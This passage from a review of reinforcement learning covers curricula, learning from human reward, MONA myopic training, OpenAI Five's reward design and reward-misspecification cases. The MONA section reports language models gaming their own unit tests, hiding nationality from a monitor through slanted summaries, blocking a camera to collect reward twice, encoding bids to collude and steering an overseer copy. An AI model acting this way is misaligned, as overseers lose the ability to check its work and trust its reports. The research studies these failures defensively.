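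| None of this training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Lengths 1 to 5 in random order | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The curriculum nearly tripled the success rate on chains of four and five. On unseen lengths, the model trained with it solved only 2 to 4 per cent, though the other models solved almost none. Motwani and colleagues also drew up to 128 answers to each longer problem and counted it as solved if any was correct. By this measure, the curriculum gave a lasting advantage over the original model, but ordinary training on single problems did not. They conclude that the curriculum taught new skills rather than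 just making existing ones more reliable. That is a reasonable reading, although 128 answers can't prove that the original model would never find a solution.

The model solved chains of problems less often than its accuracy on single problems would predict. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8 per cent of single problems should solve 68.5 per cent of pairs, but it solved 35.1 per cent. After the curriculum, the same calculation predicts 47 per cent for chains of five, but the model solved 9.8 per cent. Motwani and colleagues attribute this gap to separate skills that chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

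They also prove, for a simplified model of these skills, that training directly on long chains takes exponentially more samples per update as length grows, because failed attempts carry so little information. With a curriculum, the number grows only in proportion to length, as it does when every correct step earns a reward. But the proof assumes that the model masters each stage before it moves on. To complete 40 steps half the time, for instance, it must get each step right about 98.3 per cent of the time. In the experiment, stages ended after a fixed number of updates, and the model was far from such mastery.

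The chains list their problems in order, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do first. They test whether it can carry out a long task more than whether it can plan one. Some of the improvement transferred to problems without such a list. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent after ordinary training on single problems. The score on a test of propositional logic rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, while the geometry score fell slightly.

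### A language model as curriculum designer

A language model can also write the curriculum. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used one to divide household tasks for a simulated robot arm into subtasks. For each subtask, the model also specified what could vary, such as how far a drawer has to open, and ranked examples from easy to hard. A standard algorithm then chose the training tasks, and the robot received a reward only for completing them.

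The comparison included a method with dense rewards for each subtask and a curriculum designed by human experts, who in both cases were the researchers themselves. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Final reward only | Subtasks without a curriculum | Dense rewards | Human curriculum | LEACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
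| Put a bowl on a plate | 0.0 | 11.8 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 0.0 | 8.2 | 21.1 | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 75.9 |

LEACL beat the dense rewards on four of the five tasks and tied with them on the drawer task. On the bowl task, the results with dense rewards varied so much between seeds that the difference is uncertain. Heravi and colleagues observed that dense rewards often led to "sloppy" movements that made progress without meeting every condition for success. Other dense rewards might have worked better, although the researchers say they tuned theirs by hand for each subtask.

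Human-made curricula still performed best on three of the five tasks, but people needed several rounds to design them. The language model needed no revisions, though it did need a list of the conditions it could use to describe a task, such as whether a drawer is open. LEACL uses a curriculum to reach each of a few subtasks, but it also adds a reward for completing each one to the task's own reward, so it is not a pure curriculum.

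### What the designer supplies and what the learner stores

A designer has to know where the prize is to start an agent in state 4 of the corridor, just as they do to add a bonus for walking right. But a plain bonus stays in the reward for as long as training continues, while a curriculum ends and leaves the learner with the original task and the values it has learned. If the prize later disappears, further training can correct those values, but the bonus will keep rewarding steps to the right.

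Salimans and Chen interpret training backwards as a form of dynamic programming, which calculates long-run values starting from the end of a task. In this view, the designer sets the order of the calculation and the learner carries it out. A Q-learner learns the values that would make an ideal potential, while a learner that trains its policy directly may store only the resulting choices.

A badly ordered curriculum can waste a lot of time, but it doesn't change which policy is best, whereas a plain reward bonus can, as the bicycle example showed. Florensa and colleagues note that a policy that is best for one distribution of starting states is also best for any other that covers the same states. In practice, though, a network that stops improving partway through a badly ordered curriculum may end up doing as badly as one trained on a badly chosen reward.

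### Forgetting and wrong habits

A network may forget an earlier stage while it learns a new one, and in the 40-choice task this would undo the saving. Florensa and colleagues guard against this by mixing 100 old starting states with every 200 new ones. Motwani and colleagues assume that forgetting is unlikely because each long chain contains the shorter ones. Their results mostly support this, although accuracy on chains of three fell from 40.1 to 36.4 per cent when they added the final stage.

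Uchendu and colleagues demonstrated a more abrupt kind of forgetting. When they continued training a partly trained policy with a new, untrained value estimate, the policy got worse because the estimate guided it poorly. Their own method keeps the guide as a separate, fixed policy, so its skill is preserved while the learner develops accurate value estimates.

A policy can also learn something in one stage that is true only near the goal. In one of the mazes used by Florensa and colleagues, training from evenly spread starting states sometimes produced policies that worked only from one side, because the few early successes had all come from that side and the network learned to move in the same direction from everywhere. Starting close to the goal made this less likely but does not remove the risk. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, point out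 that an automatically generated set of starting states may be one-sided, so that the policy overfits to it or the curriculum expands slowly. They train several policies in parallel, each with its own value estimate, and periodically exchange the estimates, which improved performance and speed in their tests.

A guide can pass on its habits in the same way, because it determines where the learner practises. Uchendu and colleagues give the extreme case of a guide trained to stand still in a small maze. The early stages then don't help the learner, and it may learn more slowly than it would by exploring at random.

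## Experiments in which an evaluator judges each action by its expected consequences

With a curriculum, the learner still has to work out how early actions lead to late rewards. A person can do this for the learner by judging each action, as it happens, on where it is likely to lead. In the corridor, someone who knows where the prize is could press one key when the agent steps right and another when it steps left. The agent then only has to learn which actions this person approves of.

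### A trainer with two keys

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced a method of this kind, called TAMER, in 2009. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes how it works. People react late, so TAMER first credits the reward from each key press to the actions the agent took shortly before it, 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier in the paper's grid-world experiments. It then fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any state. Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

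This is learning with γ = 0. The model of the trainer's reward is also the value function, so the problem reduces to prediction from labelled examples, which is much easier than estimating long-run values. The drawback is that the trainer has to micromanage the agent. The reward can convey what to do in each state but not the goal of the task.

Other researchers who trained agents with live human reward had also used low discount factors, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone list six such projects. Five used values between 0.7 and 0.9, while people who program their rewards rarely go below 0.9. The sixth used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

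### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

Knox and Stone suspected the reason was that human trainers tend to give more praise than criticism. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the agent performed worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from their own earlier studies and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total. Eight of them were training *Tetris* agents that could not clear even ten lines per game.

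The corridor shows why this matters. Suppose the trainer's key presses are the only reward and match the rewards that the perfect potential produced, so a step right scores 0 and a step back from state 4 scores −0.19. A learner with any discount factor then reaches the prize. Now suppose the trainer is friendly and adds 0.2 to every score. A learner with γ = 0 behaves exactly as before, because the 0.2 is the same for every action. But a learner with γ = 0.9 in state 4 can finish for 0.2, or it can step back for 0.01, return for 0.2 and repeat this forever:

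(0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 1.0

The agent paces back and forth, as it did with the plain bonus of 0.3. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns positive reward on each pass a positive circuit. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step has a discounted return of 50, which is hard for a trainer to exceed with praise for reaching the goal.

### What happened when the discount factor changed

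Knox and Stone's first experiment used recorded feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and trained new agents on it with 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. The agents for all 19 trainers ended with the worst possible performance at γ = 1, as did those for 18 trainers at γ = 0.99. Yet with all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. All five of the γ = 1 agents that Knox and Stone watched went round in circuits.

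The trainers in the first experiment had originally taught agents with γ = 0, so they may have adapted their feedback to a myopic learner. In a second experiment, each trainer therefore taught an agent that already used the discount factor under test. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. It had a correct map of the grid and recalculated its values about 40 times per move, so failures came from the objective rather than slow learning. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and kept data from 42 of them, with 7 to 10 for each of five discount factors. Training ended after five visits to the goal or 300 steps.

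Success fell steadily as γ rose. Fewer agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.0006), and fewer did so at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not statistically significant. In 35 of the 42 reward models, at least one loop had a positive total reward.

Trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more negative than positive reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. But half of the mostly negative trainers still created a positive circuit. A trainer could avoid positive circuits by giving only punishment, which teaches the agent to end the episode as soon as possible. That works only if reaching the goal is the quickest way to end it.

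In an earlier paper on these two experiments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would usually be best in episodic tasks. They also wondered whether the problem would disappear if the task never ended.

### Tasks that start again

To test this, they sent the agent from the goal straight back to the start and let it count rewards from the next round as consequences of its earlier actions. In the corridor with the friendly trainer, walking right forever then earns 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2 at γ = 0.9, while pacing is still worth 1. Praise no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid the goal, because reaching it leads to more praise.

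With 107 trainers, success was about the same for all discount factors below 1, and the rate of complete success was highest at γ = 0.99. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent (one with a high γ and fairly long time steps) on live human reward.

The result depended on an agent that could recalculate the value of every square many times per move. In a larger task, the agent would have to concentrate on states near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction, agents took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 without it. They think praise was again the cause. Squares the agent has visited collect positive values while the rest stay at zero, so the agent prefers to stay where it has already been.

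Knox and Stone also tried a grid where a pit was closer to the start than the goal was, again at γ = 0.99. When falling into the pit or reaching the goal ended the episode, the agents with restricted planning succeeded more often than the ones that planned thoroughly, probably because agents that plan badly are less likely to find a positive circuit. They recommend myopic learning for present applications and leave far-sighted learning from human reward as a research problem.

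### Approval in place of later rewards

Knox and Stone wanted learners to succeed at the task their trainers had in mind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, instead uses myopic training to try to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. For example, a system might disable a sensor and then exploit the fact that nobody can see what it does.

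MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, the learner maximises

r_I + r_A

r_I is the immediate reward from the environment, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't enter the calculation. With a neural network, the trainer records whole episodes as usual, splits them into single steps and updates the policy as if each step were an episode of its own.

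Merely setting γ to 0 would make the learner equally short-sighted but give it no information about the future. The overseer's approval supplies that information. Farquhar and colleagues require that the approval not depend on what actually happened after the action, so the overseer has to forecast. Setting γ to a low value above 0 is different, because a large enough late reward can still affect an early action, as the prize did in the corridor at γ = 0.6. MONA completely excludes rewards after the current step. A version that counts the next few steps also has a fixed cut-off, although rewards inside that window can interact in complicated ways.

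The formula resembles HuRL at λ = 0, with the approval as the heuristic. But HuRL raises λ during training so that the real long-run rewards can correct the heuristic, and MONA is meant to prevent that correction.

### A programmer that marks its own work

The first of three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten unit tests and then a program, and the training software ran the program against those tests. A second copy of the model, which was not being trained, scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

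The two training methods used the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's score also trained the model's test writing, while under MONA only the score for the tests trained it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner had begun to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA learner earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

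The set-up made the failure easier to produce. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The length penalty also rewarded shorter, emptier programs.

### A loan officer with a hidden code

In the second test, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for that decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

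MONA reached roughly this score. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although its summaries triggered almost no penalties. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same facts more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the data favoured, than for English ones. Changing only the nationality on the application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but barely affected the MONA model's. The researchers ran five seeds of each method.

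In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the result was much the same. The overseer's approval therefore contributed little. In the programming test, too, the approval didn't account for the most important property of the tests. Both experiments show that blocking later rewards can prevent a hack, but they are weaker evidence on whether approval can supply foresight, because the model could already write a reasonable test or summary.

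### A robot that blocks the camera

In the third test, the approval had to account for an action's later consequences. On a four-by-four grid, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 per move, and an episode lasted at most 50 moves. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

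Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box, as intended, and added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. They then varied how many steps ahead the learner counted rewards. With accurate approval, a learner that counted rewards only one step ahead did the intended task, while learners with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without the hack at some horizons. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When they made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more boxes and more moves, longer horizons became safe.

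MONA training also removed the behavior from a policy that initially always blocked the camera. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the learner from discovering the hack.

In another experiment, two models bid against each other in repeated auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The models sometimes tried to collude, once by encoding their price limits in their opening bids, but they settled on honest bidding under both methods. The result was inconclusive because there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

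### What it costs

An agent trained with MONA misses any long-run reward that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder at the time, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In the loan test, the reward the agent missed was the score above 0.4, which the designers did not want. In a game with a perfectly specified reward, the same restriction would make the player weaker. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they think better monitoring is usually enough.

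MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer has to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge reliably.

The source of the approval matters as much as its accuracy. In one version of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The learner soon adjusted the tone of its summaries to steer the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Forecasts from an outside group could have a similar effect. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden code, correctly expect a high reward and bid up the approval for using it.

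### Whether approval leads back to the same behaviour

The idea of training on approval predates MONA. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no reason to pursue a plan merely because Hugh would like its result. Process-based supervision, which rewards steps of reasoning for being good steps, has a similar aim. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, such rewards don't achieve this aim if training still sums them over the whole episode. Training then favors steps that seem good and also lead to a high final score, as happened with the loan model.

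Richard Ngo objected in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that an overseer who approves of actions because of their consequences gives the learner the same information as a long-run value function. Training then pushes the learner towards the same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning would, but the overseer has to predict the consequences, a task that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the learner.

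In the camera task, suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 14. The first earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the second earns 2 − 0.14 = 1.86. If the overseer correctly forecasts the measured reward and approves of moves accordingly, a MONA agent will block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that MONA finds a best policy if the approval equals the long-run value of the next state under the best policy. They present this as evidence that MONA can be competent, but the theorem applies equally to a policy that is best only by a faulty measure. And if the designers had thought to subtract 1 for a second box, ordinary reinforcement learning would also have left the camera alone. So Ngo is right that short-sighted training is not safe in itself.

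The two methods differ when nobody has anticipated that the agent could block the camera. The overseer sees the agent push a box away from the hole, expects this to waste time and gives the push a low score. Suppose the agent happens to block the camera anyway and collects a reward of 1.86. Ordinary training credits the earlier push with that reward, but MONA does not. Under MONA the push keeps its low score, so the agent learns to avoid it even if the overseer never discovers the hack.

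The overseer could give the same low score as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the penalty would have to outweigh the whole gain from the hack, which is 0.92 in this example. Under MONA, the move only has to score slightly less than the best alternative. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged whether the advice it encodes is good or bad, so if the overseer's scores took that form, ordinary training would cancel them completely and the agent would still block the camera.

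A related argument is that errors in approval are more likely to produce poor performance than to produce an elaborate scheme, provided the overseer doesn't approve of the scheme's first steps. A small error in a reward function can give the highest reward to a long, harmful plan, which a strong optimiser will search for, whereas a small error in approval makes a single action look somewhat better than it is. Approval errors can still be serious, because a learner may repeat them at every step, as the one-step agent did when it kept choosing the wrong one of two rows.

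This defence is weaker when the agent can influence the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have one to control the approval for its present action. If the agent explains each action before the overseer scores it, training will reward persuasive explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

Ngo also warned that a policy trained myopically may still pursue long-term aims of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method removes one incentive to do so, but a large language model already has habits from earlier training, and a policy that plans ahead could earn just as much approval as one that doesn't.

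### How far the overseer's forecasts can take a learner

A learner trained on approval can outperform the person who gives it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value function of some expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose a better action than the expert's usual one. People can also often recognise a good move that they would not have found. But the quality of the evaluator's forecasts limits the learner. A good chess move gets no credit if the evaluator can't see its benefits even after long thought.

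The overseer could make new forecasts for the improved policy and train again. Repeating this is called policy iteration, a standard way to find the best policy. However, the overseer then needs to know how well the new policy does. If the overseer learns this by watching the results, they may start to approve of the early steps of a hack because high reward followed, and the protection would then be lost. Christiano suggested strengthening the overseer and the agent together, starting with simple versions of both. This helps only as long as the overseer's understanding keeps up with the agent.

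A learner may also pick up more than the overseer tells it about each action. Knox and Stone tested this with the agents that had learned the repeating grid task. They put an obstacle on the best route, two squares below the goal, and gave no further feedback. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal within 100 steps. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values. The far-sighted agents could combine the trainers' rewards with their map of the grid to work out a new route, at least when those rewards had shown where the goal was. The myopic agents had stored a judgement of each action that was based on the old route being open.

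This may not matter much while a trainer is present. If someone removes the prize from the corridor, the trainer can see that it is gone and start rewarding the agent for going to the door, and even a learner with γ = 0 will turn round. After the trainer leaves, the same learner can rely only on the trainer's old judgements.

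## The record of hand-designed dense rewards in games and robots

A trainer can't practically watch and judge every action of a system that practises for months, so designers usually put their judgements into a formula before training begins. The formula assigns a reward to each event they consider good or bad, and the agent trains on the sum of these rewards.

### Dota 2, a game of 20,000 steps

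In the video game *Dota 2*, two teams of five heroes fight, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, chose an action 7.5 times a second, so a typical 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system over ten months, mostly by having it play against itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, in a version of the game with 17 of the usual 117 heroes. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

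The team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of its entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
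| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that kills |

OpenAI Five's table penalizes a kill because the hero also receives gold and experience for it, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. They modelled the table loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending it, whereas it would lose that reward if the potential were the amount of gold it holds.

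A team might therefore have earned more by collecting gold for hours than by finishing the game, much as the bicycle earned more by circling. Two other rules discourage this. The training software subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so gold that both teams collect cancels out. It also shrinks every reward except the one for the result by 40 per cent per ten minutes of game time, so collecting gold at a steady rate forever would earn no more than 20 minutes of collecting it at full reward. Berner and colleagues added this second rule because heroes become so powerful late in a game that late rewards would otherwise dominate training. The rule also makes winning relatively more important as the game goes on. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks earns about 0.8, while winning still earns 5.

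Dense rewards like these can evidently work together with a long discount horizon. During training, the team lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds of game time to 840 (450 steps to 6,300), nearly a third of a typical game. In a separate test, they took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with various horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller.

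The contribution of the longest horizons is less clear. The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in two months. Its horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, yet it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This shows that an agent could reach that level without the longer horizon. It doesn't prove that the longer horizon was useless, because Rerun had the advantage of using the final code and game version from the start.

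OpenAI (2018) reported that its system, which had just begun to beat amateurs, often gave up gold to attack towers as a group. OpenAI took this as evidence that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". The reward table published later weakens that argument, because destroying a first-tier tower gives the five heroes a total reward of 11.25, equal to the reward for 1,875 gold, and two-thirds of it arrives gradually as the tower loses health. A learner with a much shorter horizon could therefore also have had a reason to attack.

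### What happened without the extra rewards

Large projects rarely include a control without shaping because each training run is expensive. OpenAI ran two smaller controls. In the first, an agent for the one-against-one version of the game received a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It trained about ten times more slowly than the agent with shaped rewards and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with shaped rewards.

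The second control used the full game with five heroes per side and gave the agent no reward before the end. The researchers set the discount horizon to an hour, longer than most games. The agent reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play is 0, a hand-written program is about 105 and the version that beat the world champions is 254. It learned much more slowly than an agent with shaped rewards and a 180-second horizon. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought that it played the opening poorly but coordinated late fights well. That makes sense if information about the result spreads backwards from the end of the game and had not yet reached the beginning.

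Shaping clearly saved a lot of training time in *Dota 2*. But nobody trained at full scale the agent that was rewarded only for winning or losing, so we don't know whether it would have reached champion level.

The designers put their foresight into scripts as well as the reward. These scripts bought each hero's items and chose which abilities to improve, mostly according to fixed schedules with random changes during training. Some useful behaviour, however, needed no specific reward. OpenAI's one-against-one agent had a special reward for creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own side's minor units by walking in front of them. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday and found that it had learned creep blocking without that reward.

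### Twelve steps to a diamond

In the game *Minecraft*, a player must make a series of tools before collecting a diamond, and researchers have long used this task to test long-range learning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

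DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Its policy then trains on 16-step sequences predicted by the model, and a value function estimates the rewards after those 16 steps. In the real game, the policy chooses actions directly, without planning ahead.

The diamond is the last of twelve milestones that each earn a reward of 1. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which copies the DreamerV3 set-up, lists them as a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Hafner and colleagues describe these rewards as sparse, and they are rare given that an episode can last 36,000 steps.

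With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the discount horizon is only 333 steps:

| Agent | Task length (steps) | Discount horizon (steps) | Horizon as a share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, shortest horizon | 20,000 | 450 | 2% |
| OpenAI Five, longest horizon | 20,000 | 6,300 | 32% |
| *Dota 2* agent with win-or-lose reward | 20,000 | 25,000 | 125% |
| DreamerV3 in *Minecraft* | up to 36,000 | 333 | 1% |

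If only the diamond earned a reward and it took 20,000 steps to get, the reward would be worth about 10⁻²⁶ at the start of the episode, which could hardly guide the agent's first choices. With the milestones, the agent only has to connect each action with the next item or two, as long as these are not too many steps away. DreamerV3 does look beyond the immediate reward, but with this discount factor it could hardly have learned the task unless something broke it into shorter stretches.

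The milestones contain much of the plan, because they name the right intermediate products in a workable order. A beginner with the list would know that a furnace is worth making long before finding out what it is for. But the list leaves out where to look for iron, how to survive, which movements to make and how many of each item are needed. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, for instance, and only the first earns a reward, so the agent has to learn the value of the other two from the reward for the pickaxe.

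The list of milestones alone isn't enough for a learner to reach the diamond either. In the 2024 comparison, all the algorithms received the same milestone rewards and trained for 100 million steps. Rainbow, an older algorithm, averaged 6.3 out of 12, IMPALA 7.4, and DreamerV3 9.1. A version of the approach with hints from the language model GPT-4 averaged 10.0. In Hafner and colleagues' own tests, other algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. These comparisons show that the learning algorithm matters when the milestones stay the same. Measuring how much the milestones matter would require training the same algorithm without them.

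A successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on recorded play and then improved the policy inside that model. The agent has to choose a sequence of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions from raw images, again with a discount factor of 0.997. Dreamer 4 needed less interaction than DreamerV3 but had at least as much guidance. Its policy starts by imitating the recordings, which show what successful players do, and a fixed sequence of task prompts specifies which item to pursue next. The recordings and prompts thus supply the plan that the reward supplied for DreamerV3.

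### A boat, a brick and a parked car

Designers of dense rewards can also make mistakes that a learner exploits. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress towards the finish. As with the bicycle, the agent could collect the same bonus repeatedly. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

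Other failures involve no repetition. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another, with separate rewards for reaching the brick, grasping it and stacking it. One version of the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the brick over, which raises that face without lifting the brick. Height was a good proxy for lifting only while the brick stayed upright, which the reward did not require.

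Sometimes each term in a reward function is reasonable but the proportions are wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, who had developed TAMER, and several colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check compares a car that crashes on the way with a car that never sets off. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 per metre and a penalty of 100 for a collision. A car that drives 300 metres and then crashes earns 200, while a parked car earns nothing. Lengthening the learner's horizon doesn't fix this, because the car that crashes still earns more when every reward counts in full.

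The audit is the most systematic of these three, although it examined what the reward functions favour, not how cars trained on them behaved. Single cases like the boat and the brick show that a failure can happen but not how often, because researchers are more likely to write about a funny failure than a dull one. Errors also go unnoticed in systems that succeed. For example, the version of OpenAI Five that beat amateur teams had a bug that heavily penalised it for reaching level 25.

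### Why most robots learn from rewards without the guarantee

Jeon, Heim and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful robotics projects add their rewards directly, despite the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. They compared the two approaches on a simulated MIT humanoid robot that had to run at commanded speeds and turn on command. The policy controlled ten leg joints 100 times a second, and the discount factor was 0.99, so the discount horizon was one second.

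All the robots received the same basic rewards, mainly for matching the commanded speed and not falling. One group received only these. A second also received direct rewards at every step for keeping the body upright, at a height of 0.6 metres, and the legs symmetrical. For a third group, the researchers used the same three measures as potentials and rewarded only changes in them. They trained each group ten times.

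All three groups earned similar totals of the basic rewards, though the potential-based group did slightly better and learned slightly faster. Its results were much more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for no shaping. It was also far less sensitive to the size of the added rewards. When the researchers multiplied these by factors from 0.1 to 10, the direct versions often controlled speed less well in order to score better on the added terms. A strong reward for an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner's body naturally sways and leans into turns.

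The invariance theorem helps to explain the difference. Direct rewards become part of the goal, and the robot rewarded directly for height ran at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6-metre target. With the potential-based version, it ran at 0.639 metres. The designers had picked the target by hand, so there is no reason to think it was the best height for running.

Even the potential-based group didn't strictly have the guarantee, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula after finding that it made learning unstable. At 100 steps a second, the potential changes very little from one step to the next, and a discount of 1 per cent can be larger than the change. If the robot straightens up and its potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905, it earns 0.005 without the discount, but with it the reward is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 ≈ −0.004, a penalty for an improvement.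 The theorem still holds with the discount, but a network that learns from short, noisy samples may not get far enough to benefit. Leaving out the discount changed the goal by only 1 per cent of the potential per step.

Another reason to use direct rewards is that a robot designer may not want the policy that the theorem preserves. The humanoids trained with only the basic rewards ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. A designer who wants a natural gait can treat an upright body or straight legs as part of the goal and reward them directly. In this experiment, however, the potential-based rewards also straightened the legs. Jeon and colleagues think that the inward stance helped the robots stay up early in training and then persisted, so it was probably not the best policy for the basic rewards.

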